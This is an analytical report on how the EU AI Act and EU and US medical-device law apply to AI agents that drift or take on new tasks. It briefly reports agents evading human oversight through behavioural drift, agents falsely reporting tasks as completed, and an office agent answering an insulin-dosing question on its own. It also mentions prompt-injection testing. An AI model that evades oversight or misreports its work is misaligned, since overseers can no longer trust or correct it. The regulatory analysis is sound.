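An agent sold specifically for recruitment is high-risk from the start, so its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements before release. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. The modified system counts as new and needs another assessment, though the Blue Guide lets companies skip tests on anything the change did not affect.

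Schnurr illustrates the test with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer reconfigures it to evaluate employees for promotion, gives it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together, these changes are likely to count as a substantial modification.

Schnurr finds other changes harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or adjust the scoring through settings that the vendor supplied. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Whether such a change counts as a substantial modification depends heavily on what the original assessment covered, so a provider has some control over how often it will need a new assessment. He suggests that authorities could also check periodically whether many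 small updates have added up to a substantial modification.

Article 43(4) makes room for systems that continue to learn after release. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it and recorded it in the technical documentation. Nannini and colleagues apply this idea to three kinds of change in agents:

- **Expected adaptation.** The agent chooses from a documented set of tools, retrieves documents or uses information from earlier in the same session. If the provider has assessed this behaviour, it is not a substantial modification.
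- **Continued learning.** The agent's model changes as it learns from data collected in use. This may be a substantial modification unless the provider planned and tested for it.
- **Behavioural drift.** The agent gradually starts working differently, perhaps because it remembers past sessions, combines tools in new ways or finds a way around human oversight.

Drift is the hardest kind of change to fit into the law because it may not happen on any particular date. The Blue Guide's test for software changes suits an update that somebody installs on a given day, and Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework. A provider may be able to set limits on how far an agent will drift without predicting which way it will drift. The Commission hasn't said whether that counts as having "foreseen" the change.

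Article 3(23) does not require a person to have made the change, so drift can in principle be a substantial modification. But Article 25(1)(b) transfers the duties only to a third party that *makes* one, so if an agent sold for recruitment drifts without anyone's intervention, its original provider remains responsible. Oddly, an office agent that starts doing recruitment by itself may have no responsible provider.

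An update to one system can also affect how well another works. In Schnurr's hospital example, one vendor makes a pre-planned update to a program that scores patients' surgical risk. Another vendor's program triggers ward alerts based on those scores. The alerts may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the second program, and neither program has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

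### Drift that nobody can trace

Under Article 72, providers of high-risk systems must keep monitoring them after release. For agents, Nannini and colleagues recommend saving a record of the tools, memory and operating rules at regular intervals. The provider would compare the agent's behaviour with that of the version it assessed, set automatic alerts for large differences, and follow a written procedure to decide whether a change is substantial.

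They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently be placed on the EU market if nobody can trace its behavioural drift. Providers have to show that their agent still behaves within the limits they assessed. But language models can respond differently to the same input, so an unusual action might be ordinary variation or a sign that the agent has changed. Without a record of the agent's state at the time, providers can't replay the action to find out which it was.

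A provider in this position can't demonstrate that it meets the Act's requirements for human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring. It also has to check independently what the agent did, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the computer system showed otherwise.

The reasoning is convincing, but the conclusion doesn't exclude agents whose drift the provider can detect and describe. The same paper accepts that a provider doesn't need to have solved every engineering problem before release, as long as it has identified the risks, documented how it reduces them and can detect when those measures fail. Nannini and colleagues also wrote in April 2026 that the requirements were already binding. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed them, so the conclusion now describes what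 providers will have to solve by December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

Older agents may avoid the requirements for longer. The European Commission says the Act generally applies to high-risk systems released before a cut-off date only if their designs change significantly afterwards. Its draft still gives that date as 2 August 2026. A provider could argue that drift changes an agent's behaviour but not its design.

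### Responsibility divided among several companies

Tracing a change also requires information that is split among the model's provider, the agent's provider and the deployer. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, the model provider can't anticipate every risk that appears once another company adds tools and puts the agent into use. The agent's provider needs to know the model's weaknesses, and the model provider must give it a "good understanding" of them. But this duty is vague, so a few general warnings could satisfy it, and the Act offers limited means of demanding more detail.

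Deployers decide which tools and records an agent can reach. Yet Gardhouse and colleagues find that deployers of high-risk systems have only two duties that help ensure good performance, monitoring the system and keeping logs. They consider this too little for the party with perhaps the greatest control over an agent in use. In the office example, the permissions the manufacturer sets largely determine whether the agent can read the hiring records. But a small manufacturer may not understand what those permissions allow, so giving it more duties would help only if the provider clearly explained the consequences of setting them.

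*Mind The Gap* argues that the distinction between provider and deployer breaks down when a company takes a freely available model, adds the software that makes it an agent and connects it to a live database. Under the Act, however, that company can be both provider and deployer, because it has developed an AI system and put it into service for its own use. The distinction is harder to apply when a company buys a finished agent that then extends its own reach.

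Suppliers of the outside tools that agents use often have none of these roles. Article 25(4) relies on written agreements between these suppliers and the provider of a high-risk system, and it exempts free and open-source tools. Nannini and colleagues observe that if an agent picks an unfamiliar tool at runtime, no such agreement can already be in place. The provider must still analyse how its agent interacts with other AI systems, but it cannot compel the tool's supplier to cooperate. It could restrict the agent to tools whose suppliers have signed an agreement, although customers would lose some of the flexibility they bought the agent for.

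## How do medical-device regulators decide what a product is for?

The office agent answered an employee's question about adjusting an insulin dose. A company that sells an app to do this must comply with medical-device rules before releasing it. The office agent's provider never mentions health, but it may still have made a medical device, depending on what regulators may treat as evidence of a product's purpose. In the European Union, regulators rely mainly on what the maker has written or said. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also infer a purpose from how a company designs and sells its product.

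### The European definition

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers products, including software, that their manufacturer intends for a listed medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. Article 2(12) limits the sources an authority can use to establish that intention, and customers' use of the product is not among them. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) explains that the information must come from the manufacturer and appear on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material, or in the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's assessment of the medical evidence.

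Rule 11, in an annex to the Regulation, assigns medical software to a risk class. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put a patient in immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I. An independent body has to assess products in class IIa or above, and this requirement also makes a medical AI system high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act.

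Rule 11 applies only to software that already counts as a device. The member states' non-binding guidance, MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019), covers both qualification, which determines whether software is a device, and classification, which determines its risk class. An insulin-dosing app would rank near the top of the risk scale because a wrong dose can kill. But the danger of a wrong dose does not help show that a general office assistant is a device.

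### How much does the maker's word count?

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave great weight to the manufacturer's stated purpose in a 2012 case, which the law firm Covington describes in *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012). BioSemi, a Dutch company, sold ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles, to cognitive science researchers. BioSemi stated on its website that the system was not for diagnosing or treating disease. Brain Products, a competitor that had certified a similar system for clinical use, argued that BioSemi had to do the same because a clinic could use ActiveTwo for diagnosis regardless of how BioSemi marketed it.

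The definition then in force included the "investigation" of a physiological process, which fairly describes recording brain signals. But the court held that the maker must also intend a medical purpose. It noted that the legislation concerned medical devices and referred throughout to patients, whereas BioSemi's customers were studying healthy volunteers. It also cited a recital under which general-purpose software does not become a medical device when a hospital uses it. BioSemi therefore didn't need to certify ActiveTwo, even if the hardware was capable of medical use.

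This leaves a loophole. Covington asks what would happen if a maker kept medical language off the label and then sold the product to a hospital for medical use. Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the court, had suggested that a product that by its nature is clearly meant only for medical use should count as a device however its maker describes it. The court did not elaborate on this point. Even his exception would not cover an office agent, because very little of its work is medical.

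Five years later, the court looked more closely at what a piece of software did. France required programs that help doctors prescribe drugs to have a national certificate. Philips sold one for intensive care and anaesthesia that already carried the CE marking, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. Philips and the trade association Snitem challenged the French requirement. Unusually, the company wanted its product to count as a medical device, because member states generally can't demand further certification of a device with the CE marking.

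The CJEU sided with Philips and Snitem in its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*. It held that software has a medical purpose if it compares a patient's own data with the drugs a doctor is considering, in order to detect contraindications, interactions and excessive doses, even if the software doesn't act directly on the body. But a program is not a device if it only stores and transmits records, names the generic version of a drug, or repeats the contraindications from the drug's leaflet.

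No manufacturer in Snitem denied that its product had a medical purpose, so the case is weak evidence of a shift from purpose to function. The court also repeated its view from Brain Products that use in a medical setting is not enough to make a product a medical device. Minssen, Mimler and Mak, in *When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device*, conclude that the manufacturer's intended purpose is still the most important factor. Snitem mainly helps to identify a medical function, which depends on whether the software uses one patient's data to produce new information for that patient's care.

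On 2 July 2026, the court considered both purpose and function in *Diagramm Halbach*, a case about blank plastic wristbands for hospital patients. In its promotional material, the manufacturer cited statistics on medical errors and said that such wristbands help staff check that the right patient gets the right drug and dose. A German association against unfair competition argued that a distributor should have checked for a CE marking. According to Osborne Clarke, the court discounted the safety claims because they did not describe a medical use of the wristbands themselves. The court added that the wristbands had no medical function, since a name badge would identify a patient just as well.

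A product therefore needs both a stated medical purpose and an objective medical function. The second condition prevents a maker from turning an ordinary article into a device through advertising. The outcome is less clear when a product has a medical function but its maker states no medical purpose. Osborne Clarke warns that a product covered by the Regulation remains covered even if its maker removes the medical language. This is hard to reconcile with a test that requires both conditions, unless other information from the maker still shows a medical purpose. That may often happen, because the court reads the maker's information as a recipient would understand it.

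Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?* applies the judgment to AI products. Software that transcribes a consultation or drafts a referral letter may be administrative, while software that ranks possible diagnoses or suggests doses is more likely to be a device. The firm recommends assessing each feature of a product and sometimes putting the medical functions in a separate module. The court accepted this modular approach in Snitem, requiring the CE marking only for the modules that qualified as devices.

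An office agent is hard to divide in this way because the same language model writes the reply about insulin and the reply about a late delivery. The provider has no separate dosing module to certify. The wristband case doesn't settle the matter. Although the court classified the wristbands as supplied, before any hospital printed on them, which might seem to favour the provider of an agent with no fixed task, Sidley sees limited lessons in the case for products that customers adapt later. Printing a name on a wristband also doesn't change its purpose, which is still only to identify someone.

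### "Objective intent" in the United States

US law also defines a device by its intended use but allows much wider evidence of that use. Section 801.4 of the FDA's regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, says the term refers to the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Their statements can show this intent, as can the product's design or composition and the circumstances of its distribution. The FDA can therefore reject a company's account of its intent if other evidence contradicts it.

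The FDA added the words "design or composition" in 2021. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) lists other evidence that may count, including directions to sales staff, internal documents and claims the company never made in public. The list also includes a product's "well-known uses and abuses", so a pattern of misuse by customers can help establish what the product is for. Such misuse could matter under the European definition only if the maker's own materials reflected it.

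### The WHOOP dispute

The FDA tested how far it could take this approach in a dispute with WHOOP, which makes a wearable health tracker. In 2025, WHOOP introduced a feature called Blood Pressure Insights. WHOOP says the user calibrates the feature once with an ordinary cuff, after which it estimates blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. The app told users not to rely on the estimates for medical decisions.

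The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), sent on 14 July, concluded that WHOOP's blood-pressure feature was a medical device on sale without authorisation. It argued mainly that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. The agency had treated other blood-pressure monitors as devices even though their labels never mentioned those conditions. The letter also cited WHOOP's promise of "medical-grade" insights and a gauge that marked a target range in green, yellow and orange.

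The FDA held that WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh the design, and pointed to evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. It also considered the feature risky because a falsely low estimate might reassure someone with hypertension, who might then go untreated.

WHOOP kept the feature on sale. In *We Stand By Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature*, WHOOP called it a wellness tool and relied on the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that excludes some software from the definition of a device. One exclusion covers functions that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The company also compared blood pressure with heart rate and breathing rate, which its customers already tracked.

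That comparison exposes a weakness in the FDA's main argument. Doctors also use heart rate and even body weight in diagnosis, so an "inherent association" could make a bathroom scale a medical device. The FDA's best answer is that blood pressure is more closely connected to a disease, because hypertension is by definition high blood pressure. The FDA's argument about disclaimers is stronger. If a product gives people a number and colours it to show whether it is on target, many of them will treat it as a medical result despite any disclaimer.

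No court ruled on the dispute. The FDA revised its guidance on general wellness products on 6 January 2026, and MedTech Dive reports that the agency now treats blood-pressure measurements as unregulated if they serve wellness purposes. WHOOP also adjusted the boundaries on its dial so that the feature would not seem to classify blood pressure clinically. The FDA said in its *Closeout Letter* (2026), dated 17 June, that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements against the feature "as modified".

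WHOOP had changed both the product and its labelling, and the FDA had changed its policy. The agency did not say that the feature had stopped being a device or that the disclaimers had always been enough. The regulation on objective intent remained the same, so the FDA can still use a product's design as evidence against its maker.

### What the January 2026 guidance leaves unregulated

The FDA's wellness guidance covers products that their makers intend only for general wellness and that pose a low risk. The FDA says it does not intend to examine whether such products are devices. An insulin dose would fail both conditions, since insulin treats a disease and a wrong dose is dangerous.

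In the same month, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support, meaning software that helps people make medical decisions. The Cures Act excludes some of this software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
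- It supports a healthcare professional, or gives one recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

The revision relaxed the third criterion. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted "recommendations" to mean more than one option, so software that named a single treatment did not qualify. Under the 2026 guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

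This makes it easier to sell AI assistants to doctors, who usually want one answer more than a list of options. But the exclusion still depends on a professional who reads the recommendation and can reject it. Software that gives the same advice directly to a patient does not qualify. The office agent sent its answer to the employee, so its provider could not use the exclusion even if the agent had explained its reasoning perfectly. The exclusion also would not suit an agent that carried out its own recommendation before a clinician saw it.

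### Who makes an off-label choice?

A doctor may decide that a device authorised for adults is the best choice for a particular child. Using a device for a purpose its maker did not declare is called off-label use, and US law forbids the FDA to interfere when a practitioner prescribes or administers a legally marketed device to a patient in this way. EU device law mainly regulates the companies that make and sell devices, and leaves clinicians' choices largely to national rules on professional practice.

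A maker doesn't automatically become responsible when doctors use its product in a new way. Minsk (2021), a lawyer who advises drug and device companies, notes that the FDA does not intend to treat a firm's knowledge of off-label use by healthcare providers as enough by itself to establish intended use, though it may consider that knowledge along with other evidence. Without this protection, a company that learned of such use might have to seek a new authorisation or withdraw the product.

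Off-label use is tolerable because a clinician's judgement replaces the assessment the regulator never made. The clinician can lose their licence or be sued for negligence. They can also examine the patient, ask about other drugs and notice if the treatment goes wrong. Nobody did any of this when the office agent answered the question about insulin. The employee who asked was not qualified to check the advice, and the office manager did not know the question had been asked.

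The employee wrote to a shared company mailbox and may have expected a person to reply. The agent decided that it should answer the question, though it could have passed the message to someone else. People have always looked up medical advice in books and on websites without a doctor's approval, and this would be a good comparison if the employee had knowingly asked a chatbot.

Even software that gives good answers can't take over the clinician's role, because it has no licence and no one can hold it responsible. Someone else would have to take responsibility for the choice of use. A clinician could approve each answer, which would restore the human judgement that off-label use relies on, or the maker could accept medical use as part of the product's purpose and submit evidence for it. Minssen and colleagues expected considerable uncertainty to remain over health apps and virtual assistants,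 especially where makers try to avoid the device rules or patients use devices in unintended ways. An agent that chooses its own medical tasks adds to this uncertainty, because neither the maker nor the patient has clearly decided on the use.

### Does the insulin answer make the provider a device maker?

In the EU, it does not. The agent's reply may well have had a medical function. If the agent used the employee's recent glucose readings to calculate a new dose, it did much the same as the prescribing software in Snitem. If it only repeated the insulin's leaflet, it was closer to the digital reference works that the court left unregulated. But in either case the provider has not stated a medical purpose, and Brain Products makes it hard to infer one from the agent's abilities. Recitals in the Medical Device Regulation and the earlier law also exclude general-purpose software, even when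 people use it in healthcare.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act would treat the slogan "general productivity" as covering hiring. Device law has no equivalent presumption for medical uses, which is odd because a wrong insulin dose is far more dangerous than a bad shortlist of job candidates.

The result would change if the provider published a demonstration in which the agent worked out a dose, or if its sales staff told customers that employees could ask it about their medication. Either would be a statement by the maker about the product's use and, together with the dosing function, would probably satisfy both parts of the *Diagramm Halbach* test. Under Rule 11, the software would then be in class IIb or III, depending on the harm a wrong dose could cause, and it would also be high-risk under the AI Act.

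In the US, the provider is probably not a device maker either, though its position is less secure. Its public statements are not medical, and it sold the agent to a factory for office work. The agent's design also differs from that of WHOOP's feature, which existed to produce a blood-pressure estimate. The agent can produce a dose only because its language model can write about almost anything, and if that ability were enough to make a product a medical device, every general chatbot would be one.

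The FDA would have a better case if it found that many users asked the agent about their medication and that the provider knew. The agency's assurance about off-label use would do little to help the agent's provider, because it concerns healthcare providers who use a medical product in an unapproved way. Here the user is a patient, and the agent was never a medical product. Knowledge alone would still be weak evidence of intent, but internal documents could strengthen the case, for example by showing that the provider was testing and improving the agent's answers about insulin.

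This gives the provider an awkward incentive to neglect dosing answers, since careful work on them could become evidence of a medical purpose. The provider would do better to make the agent decline dosing questions and pass them to a person. After the FDA's letter to WHOOP, a provider can't rely on a disclaimer alone, but a refusal built into the agent is part of its design.

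## How could a medical agent with open-ended tasks be approved?

A provider that wants its agent to answer dosing questions has to get it authorised as a medical device. That normally means stating what the product does and showing that it does so safely, which is hard when patients can ask it anything. FDA scientists say that the open-ended inputs and outputs of generative AI make it difficult to define the scope of a product's intended use.

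The FDA suggested some ways forward in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy, and the FDA leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Formal guidance may take years. The FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

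### Placing the insulin answer on the risk grid

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis measures how independently the function acts, from giving information that doesn't direct the user, to giving information that does, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The other measures how much harm could result if someone relied on a wrong output.

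The consultancy Innolitics, which helps companies get devices through FDA review, describes the agency's examples of low- and high-risk uses in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low-risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital, or a patient how to adjust basal insulin (the long-acting background dose), is high-risk even though the software only supplies information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is lower-risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

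The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it less directive. It is also considering whether functions for patients are riskier than those for clinicians, because patients are less able to check an answer. The agency would assess realistic conversations as a whole, since a chat can begin with general information and end with an instruction.

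The office agent is probably not a medical device under current law, but its reply to the employee with diabetes can still be placed on the grid. If the agent told the employee to take two more units of insulin that evening, it directed an action that could cause severe harm, much as in the FDA's insulin example. If it only explained how doctors usually adjust doses, the reply was less directive, though a worried patient might still act on it.

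If the agent is connected to the employee's insulin pump and changes the dose itself, a wrong dose is as dangerous as before, but the function is now at the autonomous end of the other axis, in the riskiest corner of the grid. An employee who reads a suggested dose may at least notice that it is far from the usual one, whereas the pump delivers the insulin before anyone has seen the number. If a clinician had to approve each change, the function would move back to supervised action.

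The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that a product's position on the grid does not determine whether it is a device or which risk class it belongs to. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. Without them, two companies could describe similar products differently. The Chamber also fears that sharp boundaries would lead manufacturers to design around the categories instead of the actual risk.

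The Chamber, which represents device makers and model developers, among others, objects to treating a function as riskier just because a patient uses it. It would consider the whole path from the output to the clinical decision, including any human reviewer. This test is sensible, but it doesn't help the office agent, because no clinician was involved between its reply and the injection.

A developer also has to know a product's functions before placing them on the grid. An agent that accepts any request has no complete list of functions. Its developer could treat the whole agent as high-risk or restrict what it will do.

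### Ten things to test

No one can test a medical agent on every question a patient might ask. The FDA points out that examiners don't test doctors on every case they might meet either. They test a sample of knowledge and skills, and the FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" assessment for devices. It would start with benchmarking (standard tests that don't involve patient care). The table summarises the ten proposed elements, and the developer would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk.

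| Area | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Refers urgent cases in time without sending everyone to hospital |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Keeps to its limits without refusing legitimate requests |
| Safety | Handling uncertainty | Does not sound confident about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Follows current guidelines and knows which drugs conflict |
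| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Asks follow-up questions before reaching a conclusion |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Gets doses and units right and spots implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Explains clearly and does not pressure the patient |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Gives consistent answers to repeated or reworded questions |
| Generalisability | Different groups | Works across dialects, literacy levels and populations |
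| Agents only | Agentic competence | Plans safely, notices tool errors and pauses before irreversible steps |

Staying within scope is the element closest to intended purpose. Testers would try to push the device outside its limits through emotional appeals, long conversations that gradually change the subject, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. The device would also fail if it refused too often.

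The scope test checks whether an agent stays within its declared purpose, so it only works if someone has already limited that purpose. A device for adults with type 2 diabetes fails if it starts advising on a child's epilepsy. If the declared purpose is "any health question", the same advice is within scope, and the agent passes because its purpose excludes almost nothing.

Agentic competence concerns how an agent handles the steps between a request and its result. Suppose the agent tells the pump to raise the dose and gets an error message, even though the pump made the change. An agent that just tries again could raise the dose twice. A competent agent would first read the pump's current setting, and would wait for human approval before taking a step that nobody can undo.

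The FDA would test the finished device as users will encounter it, not the general-purpose model inside it. The graders, including any that are language models, should be independent of the developers of both the device and the underlying model. Public tests have known weaknesses. For example, the questions may have been in a model's training data, or the test may have become too easy to separate good devices from bad ones.

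Device makers normally derive the pass mark for a test from a specification of what the product must do. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, device regulation expert Lenz (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't explain how to write such a specification for a product whose outputs vary and which may keep changing. Lenz says this question should arguably come before the discussion of risk and assessment.

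### From test questions to patients

Good benchmark results may not carry over to a clinic, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. It lists five approaches, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

- running the device on past patients' data
- "shadow deployment", in which the device works on live cases but its outputs don't affect care
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
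- review of the device's work on real cases by clinicians
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. For questions with no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. Wilson Sonsini notes that the agency also asks about comparison with the care patients would get otherwise, which might be a delayed appointment or nothing at all. The choice of comparison matters because an agent that looks dangerous next to a diabetes specialist could look useful to a patient who would otherwise wait three weeks to be seen.

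Shadow deployment works better for a device that gives one answer than for an agent. If the agent proposes a dose and the hospital ignores it, testers can still compare the proposal with what the doctor did. But the agent's next step depends on how the patient responds to that dose, which the patient never received. After the first few steps, testers are judging a plan for a hypothetical patient who received the agent's earlier treatments. The Chamber asked the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment produces reliable evidence, and agents would be a good first case to address.

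### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The paper suggests that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The developer could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a change of model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations, and software could check for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether supervisory AI agents could do some of the monitoring, and how to evaluate those agents.

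Innolitics strongly favours requiring less study before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the device in one group of patients, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. The firm builds monitoring systems for clients, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its argument fits agents well, because a developer that can't list an agent's tasks in advance will learn about many of them only from use.

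Monitoring is much weaker protection against rare and serious errors. If clinicians review one in every hundred replies at random, the agent will on average give a hundred dangerous answers before they see one. They are more likely to catch one if they concentrate on replies about drugs or doses, and a patient's complaint may reach the developer sooner. Even so, relying on monitoring is easier to defend for an agent that explains test results than for one that controls an insulin pump.

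The FDA may also be less willing than the paper suggests. Lenz notes that the agency had already said in guidance that later data could fill gaps in the evidence for some devices, but that in her firm's experience it has been reluctant to act on this.

The FDA mostly asks questions about agents. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three features that the agency asks about: autonomous action over many steps, the use of outside tools, and fewer opportunities for human review. The FDA wants advice on whether these call for additional evaluation or oversight. It does not propose separate rules for agents, and it accepts that some agents, perhaps including those that write up notes, are not devices.

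### UpDoc: an insulin agent with a narrow purpose

The FDA has already cleared a product that talks to patients about insulin. UpDoc, made by a Californian company of the same name, helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow a treatment plan. The FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281) after finding it substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an insulin-dose calculator already on the market.

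A healthcare provider prescribes UpDoc and chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the method of adjustment. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by typing, chatting or speaking. UpDoc calculates the next dose from the provider's settings and tells the patient what to take.

Neither the clearance letter nor the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a language model. The summary divides the cloud software into a "Clinical Service" and a "Conversation Service", also called the UpDoc Agent. The claim that the software uses language models comes from the company, which announced on 25 June 2026 that the FDA had cleared what it called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*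 (2026).

Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* compares the FDA's records with a patent and concludes that the language model conducts the conversation while a separate clinical algorithm sets the dose. This inference assumes that the announcement refers to the December clearance. After the discussion paper appeared, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The two accounts may differ over whether a language model that only collects and passes on information counts as regulated use of generative AI.

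The limits on UpDoc are easier to establish. It can't change a dose by more than 20% unless the healthcare provider sets a different limit. It can raise a dose only every three to ten days, depending on the insulin. It can lower a dose daily, but repeated reductions trigger a review by the provider. UpDoc does not interpret symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

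These limits made it possible to declare a precise purpose. Patients can phrase things however they like, but UpDoc must convert what they say into one of a few kinds of data, and it sets the dose by rules that a professional chose. The office agent had no such rules when it answered much the same question. UpDoc stops when it meets something outside its plan, whereas a general agent usually treats an unfamiliar request as another task to solve.

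The narrow design also reduced the evidence UpDoc needed. The company tested the software, its security and whether patients and clinicians could use it safely, but it did no clinical testing. The FDA could compare UpDoc with d-Nav because the two had the same intended use and calculated doses in similar ways. An agent meant to handle any medical question would have no comparable product to cite.

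### Changes approved in advance

Along with UpDoc, the FDA cleared a **predetermined change control plan**, in which the manufacturer describes future changes, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. Covington traces the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for changes that a provider has assessed in advance.

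UpDoc's plan covers five categories of change. The company may adjust default settings and definitions, add new insulin products, extend the dosing features, improve the interface, and accept data from new sources. Some of these changes are substantial, such as raising the maximum dose that healthcare providers may set or adding support for counting carbohydrates. But each change must pass all the automated tests, and data imported from another device must match manually entered values exactly. The dosing logic must also remain deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose.

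Every change must also stay within the intended use. A major change to that use requires a new submission, and selling the changed product without one would be illegal. Under the plan, the company can therefore add a new brand of insulin, but it can't extend UpDoc to children or blood-pressure drugs.

Change control plans suit planned updates better than new tasks. An update has a date, a version number and somebody who decides to release it, so the manufacturer can run the agreed tests first. When an agent takes on a new task while talking to a patient, nobody has approved a release or run those tests. The plan also couldn't include a pass mark for the task, because nobody knew what the task would be.

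A plan could still help when the general-purpose model's developer updates it, which the device maker doesn't control and which may change how the device behaves. The device maker could agree in advance to repeat the benchmarks after each update and to keep the old version if the new one fails. The FDA also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce updates, for device makers to cite in their own applications.

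In theory, a manufacturer could write a broader plan that lets an agent take on any new task of a certain kind once it passes a specified examination. Approval would then depend less on what the product is for and more on what it has shown it can do, which is roughly how society authorises doctors.

### Licensing software like a clinician

Freyer and colleagues argue in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (Nature Medicine, 2025) that device rules written for static products don't fit agents that adapt and act with some autonomy. They suggest that regulators could decline to enforce some requirements in the short term. Later, voluntary alternative pathways could rely more on evidence from actual use. In the long term, they envisage something like professional training, in which an agent gains autonomy in stages as it demonstrates safe performance.

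Two proposals to license medical AI followed in 2026, one by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in JAMA and one by Patel and Blumenthal in JAMA Health Forum. According to Innolitics, the FDA cites all three works. Lenz describes the agency's model as combining medical training, licensure, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

Licensing is attractive for open-ended work because a doctor's licence contains no list of tasks. A new doctor will meet patients whose cases no examiner foresaw, and is expected to judge when to treat them and when to call a colleague. The FDA would borrow the examination from medicine but not the broad permission a doctor gets for passing, because it would still evaluate each device for its intended use.

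One objection to licensing is that examinations may not predict how an agent behaves in use. A doctor who correctly answers a question about kidney failure has usually treated patients with it, and examiners rely on that background. A model may have memorised the question, and it may make mistakes that no doctor would. Supporters can reply that examinations are an imperfect guide to doctors too, which is why medicine adds supervised practice. Testers can also give software thousands of cases, far more than any student could sit through. The objection is therefore decisive against a licence based on examinations alone, but weaker against one earned in stages.

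Discipline is a more serious problem. The threat of losing a licence gives doctors a reason to be careful, but an agent has no career to lose. Withdrawing a faulty agent's licence would remove it from every hospital at once, but would also leave all its patients without it. Any penalty meant to encourage caution would have to fall on people or companies.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups would benefit from such a rule, since their members might otherwise be blamed. They are right about who can test the model, but a hospital that connects an agent to its prescribing system also affects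 the risk.

It is also uncertain who could issue a licence. In the United States, the states license doctors, while the FDA regulates devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

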